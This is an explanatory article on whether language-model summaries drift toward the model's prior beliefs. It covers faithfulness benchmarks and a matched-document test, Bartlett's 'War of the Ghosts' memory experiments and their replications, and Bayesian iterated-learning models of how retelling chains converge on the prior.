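# Do AI summaries drift toward what the model already believes?

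## What it means for a summary to drift toward prior beliefs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. People use them to summarize research papers, news articles and meeting minutes. Training gives a model strong expectations about what such documents contain, but some documents don't match those expectations. A summary drifts toward prior beliefs if it follows the model's expectations where the document says something different. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied a similar question in people and found that their retellings of an unfamiliar story were more ordinary than the original.

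In an invented trial, researchers give half the volunteers a vitamin and the rest a placebo, and they report that more people died in the vitamin group. A model summarizes the report in one line as "The vitamin lowers mortality." The report is the *source*, the text that the model has to summarize. The model's *prior* is what it would have expected before reading the report, which for a vitamin is probably some benefit or no effect. Here, "expected" means only that the model gives one statement a higher probability than another. Much of the prior rests on *parametric knowledge*, the information that training has stored in the model's numerical weights and that the model can produce without a source.

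The one-line summary is unfaithful, because *faithfulness* is agreement with the source. It might still be factual, since *factuality* is agreement with the world, if the trial was a fluke and the vitamin does prolong life. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. The paper classes this answer as a *hallucination*, the field's word for output that conflicts with the material the model had to work from or isn't supported by it.

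*Drift toward the prior* is a faithfulness error in which a summary shifts a claim from what the source reports toward what the summarizer expected. It counts as drift even if the summary ends up closer to the facts than the source, because it still misleads a reader who wanted to know what the source reported.

### Outcomes that look like drift

Strictly speaking, a summary drifts only when it changes the source's content toward what the model already believes, without acknowledging the change. A model could make other errors in summarizing the vitamin report, or appear to, and most studies of summaries count several of these together.

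| Line in the summary (invented) | What happened | Drift? |
|---|---|---|
| "The vitamin lowers mortality." | Silent reversal | Yes, in the strict sense |
| "The trial tested a daily vitamin in 4,000 adults." | The surprising claim is missing | A weaker form, if surprising claims go missing more often |
| "The vitamin may have some link to mortality." | The claim is softer than in the source | A weaker form, on the same condition |
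| "The vitamin raised mortality by 21 percent." (The report gives 12.) | Random error | No |
| "The vitamin, which skin also makes in sunlight, raised mortality." | A true fact from outside the source | No |
| "The vitamin raised mortality. Note: most earlier trials found no harm." | Open flag | No |

Omission is the hardest of these to judge. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so omissions are evidence of drift only if unexpected claims disappear more often than expected ones of equal importance. Checking this requires someone to count what is absent, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no stretch of text to check. They instead change one fact in the source ("nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "nearly two thirds"), keep the summary as it was, and measure how far the summary's probability falls under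 a language model. The probability should fall sharply if the summary contains the fact and barely move if it doesn't.

On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method ranked a summary that omitted the fact above one that included it in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons. Guessing would give 50 percent. The best rival method, which compared only the summary's wording with the missing fact, did so in 64 percent. But rewording the source also shifts the probabilities, and when Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, their method's figure fell to between 59 and 62 percent. The method is not yet dependable enough to count lost claims automatically.

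Softening a claim that contradicts the model's prior beliefs moves the reader partway toward those beliefs. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) labels a summary as hedged when a study that "confirmed" something in the source only "claims" or "suggests" it in the summary. Some models may hedge everything, so the useful measure, as with omission, is how much more often they soften unexpected claims than expected ones.

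A model can make random errors that don't depend on its prior beliefs. When summarizing a BBC article, one system attached a real detail to the wrong thing. It placed a power station in Swansea, which the article mentioned only as a man's home.

True additions are harder to classify because they do draw on the model's prior beliefs. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The first name and office came from parametric knowledge and didn't displace anything the article reported. Annotators for *FaithBench* (2024), a set of human-marked summaries from ten models, had a separate "benign" label for such additions, but their agreement on when to use it was poor.

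An open flag leaves the source's claim intact and lets the reader see the disagreement. Zahraei and colleagues accept such a summary as faithful if the note of doubt is separate from the claim. They count a summary as a failure if it inserts the word "falsely" into its account of the study, or ends with a "however" and a correction. But neither is drift in the strict sense, because the disagreement is visible and the reader can still work out what the study concluded. A refusal to summarize isn't drift either, and it at least sends the reader back to the original. A single error rate would not distinguish a model that refuses from one that silently reverses the finding.

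### A test with matched documents

One bad summary cannot establish drift. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from PEGASUS, an older summarization model. PEGASUS summarized a 2015 CNN article about Vice President Joe Biden and a 2021 CNN article about President Biden, and it wrote "Vice President Joe Biden" both times. The first summary was correct, but the title could have come from the article or from memory, since the two agreed. The second summary contradicted its article, which suggests the title came from memory, but it might also have been a slip. Distinguishing drift from slips requires counting errors across documents that differ only in whether they agree with what the model already believes.

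A test that would settle the matter for a given model has four steps:

1. Ask the model, with no document in the prompt, what it takes to be the case, and keep the claims on which its answers are firm.
2. Write two versions of a document that are identical except for one claim, which fits the model's answer in one version and contradicts it in the other.
3. Have the model summarize each version separately, with the same instructions.
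4. Count the errors about that claim in each version, and record whether each error moved toward the model's earlier answer.

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 such pairs, the model misreports the claim in 2 of the expected versions and 9 of the unexpected ones. In 8 of those 9, the summary contains the answer the model gave in the first step. The 2 errors are a baseline for ordinary mistakes, because drift toward the prior wouldn't change a claim that already matches it. Something about the unexpected claims must account for the 7 additional errors.

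The extra errors need not come from the prior. A document with a strange claim may read awkwardly and cause more mistakes of every kind. The direction of the errors can help separate these explanations. If the claim names a city, awkward reading would scatter the errors among dozens of wrong cities, so it would be a very poor explanation for eight out of nine errors matching the model's own earlier answer. For a claim with only two possible values, such as "raised" or "lowered", direction adds nothing, since any reversal of an unexpected claim matches the prior. The comparison between versions is then the only evidence.

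It also takes more pairs than one might think. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, uses only the pairs in which one version came out right and the other wrong, and checks whether they split evenly between the two versions. If no pair in the invented experiment had both versions wrong, there are 11 such pairs, split 9 to 2. Eleven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen. With 940 pairs and the same error rates, the split would be roughly 85 to 19, which chance could not plausibly explain.

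Nine hundred and forty is the number of pairs that Zahraei and colleagues built. Their documents average 264 words and present one claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The wording around the claim stays fixed. For each model they compute a "FaithGap":

FaithGap = faithful share of summaries (claim fits the belief) − faithful share (claim conflicts with it)

With the invented numbers above, the gap is 98 minus 91, or 7 percentage points. A model that summarized both kinds of document equally well would score zero. The test also includes political, moral and unsettled scientific claims as a control, because a model should hold no firm belief about them and the gap should disappear. One weakness is that the two versions in each pair differ in whether the claim is true. This makes truth a proxy for belief, but a model can be ignorant or mistaken about a given fact.

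Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, measured the prior more directly, in models of an older type. In one procedure, they gave the model a document containing only a full stop, along with the opening words of a human-written summary, and read off the probability it assigned to the name that came next. If the probability passed a threshold, they treated the name as something the model already knew and swapped it for another throughout the article, so that Daniel Radcliffe might become Rupert Grint. This ties the test to each model's own expectations. However, their scores measure how much worse a model does on the altered article, but they don't record what errors it makes.

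### Contradictions and additions

Most published error rates for summaries are based on a different, older way of classifying errors. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) divides hallucinations by where their material comes from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source, usually contradicting it. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the source does not contain. One news article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it falsely combines a name and an office from the article. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic because the article does not give the year.

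Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from each of four systems, all far weaker than today's models. Between 73 and 79 percent of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, as did 77 percent of the sentences written by BBC journalists. The dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, so systems trained on thousands of these pairs learned to add information. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but even for the best system, more than 90 percent of the hallucinations were erroneous. Contradictions of the source were rarer, appearing in 17 to 20 percent of system summaries and 7 percent of the journalists' sentences.

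A year later, Cao and colleagues studied 800 summaries of articles from the same BBC collection, written by a newer system, BART. They checked each of the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in the summaries. The article supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 had no support in the article but were true, 421 had no support and were false or could not be confirmed, and 55 misused something from the article. About half of the unsupported additions were therefore true, a higher share than Maynez found. The results differ partly because Maynez's annotators judged whole sentences, so one false detail made a sentence count as false even if its other details were true, while Cao's team judged every detail separately. BART was also a stronger system.

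The same paper gives the prior a number. For a name *e*, with *c* the rest of the summary and *S* the source:

prior probability = P(*e* | *c*), posterior probability = P(*e* | *c*, *S*)

The first number is how likely the name is given only the surrounding sentence, and the second is how likely it is given the article as well. The false additions clustered where both numbers were low. They look more like weak guesses than strong expectations overriding a text, which is a good reason not to read a high hallucination rate as a high rate of drift. The finding is limited because Cao and colleagues had excluded the 55 cases in which a summary misused the article.

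Drift doesn't fit well into the older division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. PEGASUS's "Vice President" came from outside the 2021 article, as an extrinsic hallucination does, and contradicted it, as an intrinsic one does. Either label would group it with cases of a different kind, such as Swansea's power station (intrinsic) or Mr Juncker's first name (extrinsic).

The problem persists in newer systems. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On science news, one of the study's five collections, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores recovered when the checkers allowed outside knowledge. The human writers had more often added context on purpose, whereas the models'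 additions were more often invented, and a check against the source alone penalizes both.

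## How people retell unfamiliar stories

Between 1913 and 1916, Frederic Bartlett asked people in Cambridge to read stories and look at pictures, and then reproduce them from memory. He wanted to know how a story or design changes when one culture borrows it from another, so he chose much of his material because it was foreign to them. He later described the experiments in *Remembering* (1932).

Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a story of about 330 words that the anthropologist Franz Boas had recorded from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, a Native American language. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid, and one of the two agrees. During the fighting he hears a warrior call out that he, the young man, is wounded. He feels no pain, and he concludes that the warriors are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone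 what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, which the story never explains, and he dies. The version Bartlett used was already a retelling. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, notes that Boas had smoothed the translation and that Bartlett cut a line about blood coming out of the man's anus, apparently to spare his British readers.

Bartlett used two procedures with the story. In *repeated reproduction*, one person read it twice, wrote it down after about 15 minutes, and wrote it again after longer and longer intervals, in one case ten years. In *serial reproduction*, the first person's version went to a second person, who read it and wrote it down for a third. Researchers also call this a *transmission chain*, and it works like a written version of the party game Telephone. Everyone after the first person sees only the previous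 person's version, so a detail that one person leaves out is lost to the rest of the chain.

### What readers changed

One reader wrote down the story 20 hours after reading it, and DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reprints the result from Bartlett's book.

| In the story | In the recall |
|---|---|
| Two men hunt seals | They go fishing |
| They hide behind a log | Missing |
| One man won't join the raid, because he might die and his relatives don't know where he is | He refuses "on the ground of family ties" |
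| The other man hears that he is wounded and decides that his companions are ghosts | Somebody is hurt, and a cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts |
| Something black comes out of his mouth | Something black comes out of his mouth |

The reader replaced seal hunting with fishing, which an English reader would expect two men to be doing at a river. Bartlett saw this change often, and by their second attempt more than half of his readers had also turned the canoes into boats. The ghosts in this recall have changed sides, which makes the battle simpler. But the reader did not make everything more sensible, because the young man now gets home "none the worse" and dies the next morning for no reason. The reader also kept the strangest detail in the story, the black thing that comes out of the young man's mouth.

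Bartlett called the way readers dealt with strange material *rationalization*. They gave it a setting and an explanation from their own experience until it no longer puzzled them. One reader recalled that he had first taken the story to be supernatural and then decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which "made the whole thing more comprehensible". Others took the black thing to be the dying man's breath or soul. Wagoner adds that such an interpretation sometimes appeared only in a reader's comments on the first recall, then replaced the original wording in the next one. Other readers changed the seals to fish without noticing.

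The changes went further in the chains. Wagoner reprints nine successive versions of the ending from one chain. In the first, a "black thing" rushed from the man's mouth, and by the third a "great black thing" flew out. The fourth person wrote that "his soul fled black from his mouth", and the fifth left out the color. The eighth version reports only that his spirit left the world, and the ninth only that he died. From the sixth person on, nobody in the chain had read about anything black, so even a perfect copy of the version they read would have had the wrong ending.

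This is weak evidence of drift when judged by the test with matched documents. Bartlett printed whole retellings and discussed them one by one, with few counts. The psychologist Henry Roediger complained in 1997 that the book did not contain a single true experiment. Bartlett also passed a newspaper report of a cricket match along a chain of readers, most of whom followed the sport, and found nearly every possible error in their versions. People garble familiar material too, and Bartlett's few counts don't provide a baseline error rate for comparison.

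Irving Paul came closer to a controlled comparison in 1959. He wrote a second version of "The War of the Ghosts" that supplied the missing links between events, and people remembered it more accurately than the original. They remembered a story about secretaries more accurately still. Bartlett's story was therefore hard to remember partly because it had gaps, which make a story hard to remember wherever it comes from.

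Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, tried to separate the effects of familiarity and coherence. Their participants retold a story on five consecutive days. One experiment compared a story told in order with a scrambled version. Another compared two new stories that made equal sense and had the same overall content, but only one followed the familiar arc of "Cinderella". A program scored the similarity of each pair of retellings by multiplying the share of sentences that had a counterpart in the other retelling by a measure of how well the order matched. The ordered story and the familiar one both changed less from day to day, and different people's versions of them were more alike. So familiarity made retellings more consistent even when coherence was equal. But the scores don't measure whether people made the unfamiliar story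 more like "Cinderella".

In *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, Wagoner and Gillespie (2014) had 20 people recall "The War of the Ghosts" in pairs. They made much the same changes as people working alone, but several added that the young man was himself a ghost. Nothing in the text directly suggests this, and it doesn't appear in Bartlett's data. The researchers guessed that the idea came from films such as *The Sixth Sense*, whose hero discovers at the end that he is dead. If they are right, readers' errors had changed along with their expectations over ninety years, which ordinary forgetting would not produce.

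### Whether the results replicate

In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson suggested that Bartlett's readers had knowingly made things up to fill gaps. When they told their own participants to write down the story immediately after hearing it, and to include only what they were sure of, they found few errors. But as Wagoner points out, immediate recall leaves little time for a memory to change. Gauld and Stephenson also didn't count as errors omissions or replacements such as "boats" for "canoes", which matter most for the question of drift.

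Bartlett's readers remembered less with each new test, but other researchers had found that people remembered more. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the disagreement mainly to timing. When the gaps between tests are short, people recall details they missed on the previous test, even from "The War of the Ghosts", but they forget details when the gaps last days or months.

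Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed Bartlett's procedure closely. They tested people 15 minutes after reading, again a week later, and then after six months if they could still find them. They classed each item from the story as accurate, missing, slightly reworded or seriously distorted. People remembered less each time, and a growing proportion of what they remembered was distorted. (As an invented example, a reader who distorted 8 of 40 recalled items after 15 minutes and 8 of 16 after six months would have gone from a fifth distorted to half.) After long delays, people also added statements that were not in the story.

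Bergman and Roediger also tested Gauld and Stephenson's explanation by giving some people strict instructions and others loose ones. The instructions seemed to make a difference after 15 minutes but not after a week. Deliberate invention may therefore explain some of the early errors, but it can't explain why distortion grew.

Bergman and Roediger wrote that nobody before them had successfully replicated Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments. Wagoner disagrees and lists earlier studies that later psychologists had forgotten. Some of these used chains of people or other stories, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a replication. Later results are more consistent. Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019), in *Repeated reproduction*, ran the experiment in French with 18 pairs of people and confirmed that the strangeness of the story made it harder to understand. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues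 (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played students a recording of the story and found that what helped them remember it could also distort their memory of it. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared chains with individuals who retold the story repeatedly. Chains lost more of the original and produced more distortion for each correct item that survived.

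A 1962 study by Ronald Johnson fits Bartlett's account less well. If ordinary versions of events are easier to remember, details that readers made more conventional in their first recall of "The War of the Ghosts" should be more likely to reappear in their second than details they reproduced exactly. Johnson found the opposite. Wagoner replies that readers may have reproduced details exactly because those details were ordinary to begin with, which Johnson's comparison can't rule out.

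### How unreliable Bartlett thought memory was

Textbooks often credit Bartlett with showing that memory is always more or less wrong. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that neither his experiments nor his theory supports this. They concede that he invited the misreading. One of his summaries describes remembering as "hardly ever really exact", and a 1996 encyclopedia repeats the phrase almost word for word. But Bartlett's book also contains striking examples of accuracy. A Swazi herdsman could recall the exact details of cattle sales, and one reader of "The War of the Ghosts" still knew two of its place names ten years later.

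Ost and Costall think these cases follow from Bartlett's theory. He held that people remember with the help of a *schema*, an organized body of past experience, such as a herdsman's knowledge of cattle or a reader's sense of how stories go. Material that fits a schema should last well. Material should change most when it doesn't quite fit but comes close enough for the reader to absorb it anyway.

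Researchers tested part of this in 2022 with 80 psychology students in 16 chains of five. Each student read and rewrote two ghost stories, "The War of the Ghosts" and the urban legend of the vanishing hitchhiker, in which a driver gives a lift to a girl who disappears from the back seat and turns out to have died two years earlier. People rated the hitchhiker story as far more familiar in setting, structure and language. Half the chains wrote as if for a police officer, with instructions not to guess, and the other half wrote as if for a friend.

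| Averages over the five positions in the chain | Details kept | Themes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for a police officer | 25 percent | 64 percent |
| Writing for a friend | 20 percent | 55 percent |

Students kept 24 percent of the details of the familiar hitchhiker story and 21 percent of those of "The War of the Ghosts". The difference was real but small, and they kept the broad themes of both about equally well. Writing for a strict audience improved recall of the hitchhiker story only. When students wrote for a friend, they recalled it no better than the unfamiliar story. The researchers' explanation is that an instruction to be careful helps only readers who have understood enough of the story to follow it.

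"The War of the Ghosts" also didn't decay faster along the chain than the legend did, although one might have expected repeated retelling to distort it more. But the scoring may miss some of the distortion. A student who wrote that the men went fishing got full credit for the theme of a fishing or hunting trip. That is a sensible way to measure how much of a story survives, but it counts the change to fishing, Bartlett's classic example of drift, as a success.

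### When strange details survive

Some strange ideas are easier to remember than ordinary ones. Psychologists call an idea *minimally counterintuitive* if it breaks one basic expectation about a kind of thing and keeps the rest, like a dog that talks or a statue that weeps. A dog that talks, walks through walls and is in two places at once breaks too many to qualify. A diner who asks for the bill before the food arrives doesn't qualify either, because the behavior is strange but breaks no basic expectation about people or restaurants.

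In *Spreading non-natural concepts* (Barrett and Nyhof, 2001), 48 American students read folk tales from unfamiliar cultures and recalled items that violated expectations better than mundane ones. When another 52 students passed on a written story in a modified version of Bartlett's chain, they preserved the violations better than both the common items and the merely bizarre ones. Two further experiments with spoken stories gave the same result. The usual explanation is that a talking dog attracts attention because it violates expectations, but readers can easily work out what it might do next because it is otherwise an ordinary dog. Other psychologists have proposed that the most memorable stories are mostly ordinary, with a few such violations.

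This looks like the opposite of what Bartlett found, and experiments on stereotypes complicate it further. Wagoner describes one by Yoshi Kashima (2000), who passed a story about a man and a woman along chains of five people. People early in the chain tended to reproduce details that went against gender stereotypes, but toward the end, details that fitted the stereotypes survived better. An experimenter who tested only the first person might have concluded that surprising details survive better.

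Stereotypes can also reverse a detail. In the 1940s, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman showed people a picture of a subway car in which a white man holds a razor, and had them describe it to others, who passed the description on. In more than half of the chains, the razor ended up in the hand of a Black man. Adrian Bangerter (2000) had people retell a scientific account of human reproduction, and over successive retellings the sperm became active and the egg passive. Allport and Postman's result would be stronger if they had also used a picture in which a Black man held the razor, to show how often it moved to a white man's hand.

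Ost and Costall's reading of Bartlett suggests that these findings can be reconciled if a strange detail is most likely to change when it resembles something familiar. Hunting seals is close to fishing, so a reader can replace one with the other without noticing. A reader can also swap the roles of a woman who repairs the car and her husband who cooks, because the result is an ordinary sentence. A talking dog has no similar familiar counterpart, so a reader might forget it but is unlikely to mistake it for something else. Bartlett noticed that small, apparently meaningless details often resisted change "in an astonishing manner".

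In "The War of the Ghosts", something black comes out of a dying man's mouth. It resembled nothing that an English reader knew, yet one person still remembered it after 20 hours. It also lasted through a chain of retellings until somebody made it fly out of the man's mouth. That made it resemble a familiar idea, the soul leaving the body, and the next person wrote "soul". A possible explanation is that people replace a detail when it is close to something familiar, and are more likely to keep it when it resembles nothing they know. No experiment has tested this explanation across all these kinds of material. If it is right, slightly unexpected claims are the most likely to drift in a summary, and outlandish ones may be safer.

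### Retelling without the text

Bartlett's readers had to write from memory, but a model usually has the whole document in its prompt while it writes a summary. The growth in distortion between 15 minutes and six months therefore has no direct counterpart in summarization. A model that has to reproduce a text from its weights is more like Bartlett's readers. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, researchers trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on its own reconstruction of a compressed version of "The War of the Ghosts", then gave it the opening words and let it continue. Its version was more distorted than the reconstruction it had trained on.

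Bartlett's readers made their most significant changes in the first recall, about 15 minutes after reading, so not all of his results depend on long delays. Over six sessions, Harry Kay (1955) reread the original aloud to his participants after each recall so that they could correct their mistakes, but they kept reproducing their own first versions. Kay concluded that people do most of their reconstructing when they take in a story and first write it down.

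Bartlett found that expectations affect even perception. He showed people a picture for a fraction of a second, with a nearly illegible sign beside a gate, and 80 percent of them read the sign as a warning to trespassers. People rely more on expectation when they can't make out the source clearly, and Bayesian models of retelling quantify this trade-off. A document in a prompt is fully legible, and the model can draw on it at every word, whereas Kay's participants heard the story repeatedly but had to write it from memory.

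## Why retelling should move toward the reteller's prior

Bartlett's participants read a nearly illegible sign by combining the marks they could make out with what such signs usually say. *Bayes' rule*, a formula from probability theory, gives the correct mixture of the two. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. After scaling, so that the probabilities add up to 1, the result is the *posterior*:

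P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is the evidence, and P(*d*) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that two men at a river in a story are fishing and a 20 percent chance that they are hunting seals. The reader has a copy of the story and knows that the copyist swaps "fish" and "seals" one time in ten. The copy has "seals". Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for seals and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for fishing. Dividing each by their total, 0.26, gives 69 percent for seals and 31 percent for fishing. Even a reader who reasons perfectly should therefore think there is almost a one in three chance that the copy is wrong. If the copy had "fish", the posterior for fishing would be 97 percent.

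### How a chain loses its source

Suppose the reader picks one of the two versions at random, with those odds, and writes the next copy with the same rate of slips, and every later reader does the same. Researchers call this *iterated learning*. Each learner infers something from what the previous learner produced, then produces the material for the next. Linguists introduced it as a model of how languages change over generations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where the chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule and has the same prior.

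The proof starts with the probability that a reader picks a different meaning from the one the previous writer had in mind. A writer who is thinking of seals writes "seals" 90 percent of the time, and the reader then picks fishing with a probability of 31 percent. The other 10 percent of the time, the writer writes "fish", and the reader picks fishing with a probability of 97 percent. The story therefore switches from seals to fishing with a probability of 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 37 percent before the inputs are rounded. The probability of the opposite switch, calculated the same way, is about 9 percent.

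These two numbers determine everything that follows, because each reader sees only the latest copy. A process like this, whose next step depends only on its present state, is called a *Markov chain*. The table shows the probability that a reader has seals in mind for each way the chain could begin.

| Readers so far | Chain began with seals | Chain began with fishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 0 percent |
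| 1 | 63 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 | 43 percent | 14 percent |
| 3 | 32 percent | 17 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent | 19 percent |
| 10 | 20 percent | 20 percent |

Both columns end at 20 percent, which is the prior. By the tenth reader, the original story makes practically no difference.

The chain stays there because the switches balance. Out of 100 chains in which 20 readers have seals in mind and 80 have fishing, about 7.5 switch from seals to fishing (37.4 percent of 20) and about 7.5 switch back (9.4 percent of 80). A split that reproduces itself in this way is called a *stationary distribution*. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the prior is stationary for any number of hypotheses and any kind of evidence:

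1. If the writer's hypothesis follows the prior, a given copy *d* turns up with probability Σ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*), summed over the hypotheses. That is P(*d*), the denominator in Bayes' rule.
2. The next reader picks hypothesis *h* with probability P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*).
3. Multiplying the two cancels P(*d*). Summed over all possible copies, the reader's probability of picking *h* is Σ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*).
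4. A writer with *h* in mind has to write something, so the values of P(*d* | *h*) add up to 1. What remains is P(*h*), the prior.

Intuitively, the source enters the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step. Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe the outcome in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*: after a while, "learners will be taught nothing they don't already know".

The chain converges only if it can get from any hypothesis to any other. If writers never made errors and every copy were unambiguous, a story about seals would always stay a story about seals. Ambiguity lets the prior influence the chain even when errors are rare. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, each learner hears how a speaker responds to a single object and has to choose between two languages that agree on half of all objects. The favored language has a prior of 60 percent. When speakers make errors 5 percent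 of the time, their formula implies that each learner closes about 60 percent of the remaining distance to the prior. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, each learner still closes about 50 percent. Half of the time, the learner meets an object that both languages treat alike, learns nothing about which language the speaker was using, and relies on the prior. A retelling that leaves out what the men were hunting would have the same effect on the next reader.

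### Retelling as a weighted average

Many claims are about amounts, and for these the pull of the prior takes a simple form. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the theorem to Bartlett's chains. They assumed that the reteller's prior is a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the reteller perceives the source with Gaussian noise. The average retelling is then a compromise:

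expected retelling = *w* × source + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

*w* = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

The weight on the source, *w*, is close to 1 when the reteller sees the source clearly or has only vague expectations. It's 0.9 if the noise's standard deviation is a third of the prior's, and 0.99 if it's a tenth. With a source value of 10 and a prior mean of 0, the average retelling changes as follows.

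| Weight on the source | After 1 retelling | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

A bias of 1 percent per retelling would be very hard to detect in a single retelling, but it would remove almost 40 percent of the original value over 50 retellings. Chains can therefore reveal a prior that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they can also make a harmless bias look alarming if the reader overlooks the number of retellings.

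In this model, shifting the estimate toward the usual width makes it more accurate on average, because someone who glimpses an extraordinarily wide fish has probably seen a fairly wide fish and misjudged it. This becomes a problem in a chain, where the next person treats the corrected estimate as a fresh observation and corrects it again.

### Tests on people

Xu and Griffiths tested the model with drawings of fish that varied only in width. They first trained participants to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish, to give them a prior. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Participants then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it. Each person's answers became the fish shown to the next person. Each group had 18 people and 120 parallel chains, which all started from the same even spread of widths.

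The first person's answers averaged about 4.2 cm in both groups. The eighteenth person's averaged 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrow fish and 3.68 cm in the other. The chains separated in the direction the model predicts, but the gap of about 0.5 cm was less than half the gap between the trained averages. Both groups' final answers were also well below the widths they had learned. The pattern was the same when each participant unknowingly reproduced their own earlier answers, with averages of 3.32 and 4.01 cm.

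Xu and Griffiths suspected that people had arrived with their own ideas about how wide fish are. They ran the task again on 28 people without training, and the chains settled at an average of 3.54 cm. The widest starting fish shrank and the narrowest grew, so people weren't just drawing everything smaller. Xu and Griffiths concluded that the trained groups had compromised between their training and this older expectation. This explains the result for the group trained on wide fish. But a compromise should fall between the trained and untrained averages, and the other group ended at 3.20 and 3.32 cm, below both, so something else was also making the fish narrower.

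In the last experiment, people learned about two species of fish, one narrow and one wide. When color showed which species a fish belonged to, 34 out of 35 people gave answers that settled into two clusters. When all the fish were gray, 18 out of 34 did. For the people whose answers formed two clusters, the chain preserved the shape of the prior as well as its average.

The fish experiments gave people a prior. In 2007, researchers tested one that people already had. Earlier work had shown that people find a rising straight line the easiest relationship to learn. The researchers put 288 psychology students in Louisiana into 32 chains of nine. Each student learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another, from 50 examples with feedback, and then predicted heights without feedback. Those predictions became the next student's examples. Eight chains began with a rising line,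 where wider meant taller, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

Twenty-eight of the 32 chains ended on a rising line, usually within a few students. Eight of those had started there, so 20 of the 24 chains that started elsewhere moved to a rising line. Three chains ended on a falling line and one never settled. These exceptions are compatible with the theorem, because a chain should visit each hypothesis in proportion to its prior probability, and people may well consider a falling line the next most likely. This is better evidence than "The War of the Ghosts", since the researchers knew the students' bias beforehand and varied the source. But a line on a graph is very different from a story, and the students were learning a rule, whereas Bartlett's readers were recalling a text.

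### When chains don't settle on the prior

The theorem assumes that learners sample, choosing each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability. In Griffiths and Kalish's example with two languages, learners who instead always pick the most probable hypothesis would end up with the favored language about 95 percent of the time when speakers make errors 5 percent of the time, although its prior is only 60 percent. This is because they always choose the favored language when they learn nothing from an ambiguous object, while samplers would still choose the other language 40 percent of the time.

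Picking the more probable version doesn't always exaggerate the prior. In the seals example, a reader who does this would accept whichever word the copy has, since even when it says "seals", the probability of seals is 69 percent. Slips in both directions are equally common, so the chain would end up evenly split, and the 80 percent prior would have no effect. If half of all copies left the animal out, the same readers would fill every gap with fishing, and fishing would rise to about 92 percent. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, point out that the exaggeration grows as each learner receives less data. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* concludes that such exaggeration can turn a weak bias in individual learners into a near-universal feature of languages. A strong pattern at the end of a chain therefore doesn't prove that anyone in it had a strong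 prior.

When people's priors differ, the most biased learners have a disproportionate influence on the chain, so it doesn't simply average the priors. Navarro and colleagues found this in simulations and an experiment. If half the readers in the invented example have no preference between fishing and seals, and the other half are 99 percent sure of fishing, the average prior for fishing is 74.5 percent, but the chain settles at about 85 percent. This happens because the readers without a preference mostly pass on what they receive, including the biased readers' changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes the general effect of mixed biases as an open question.

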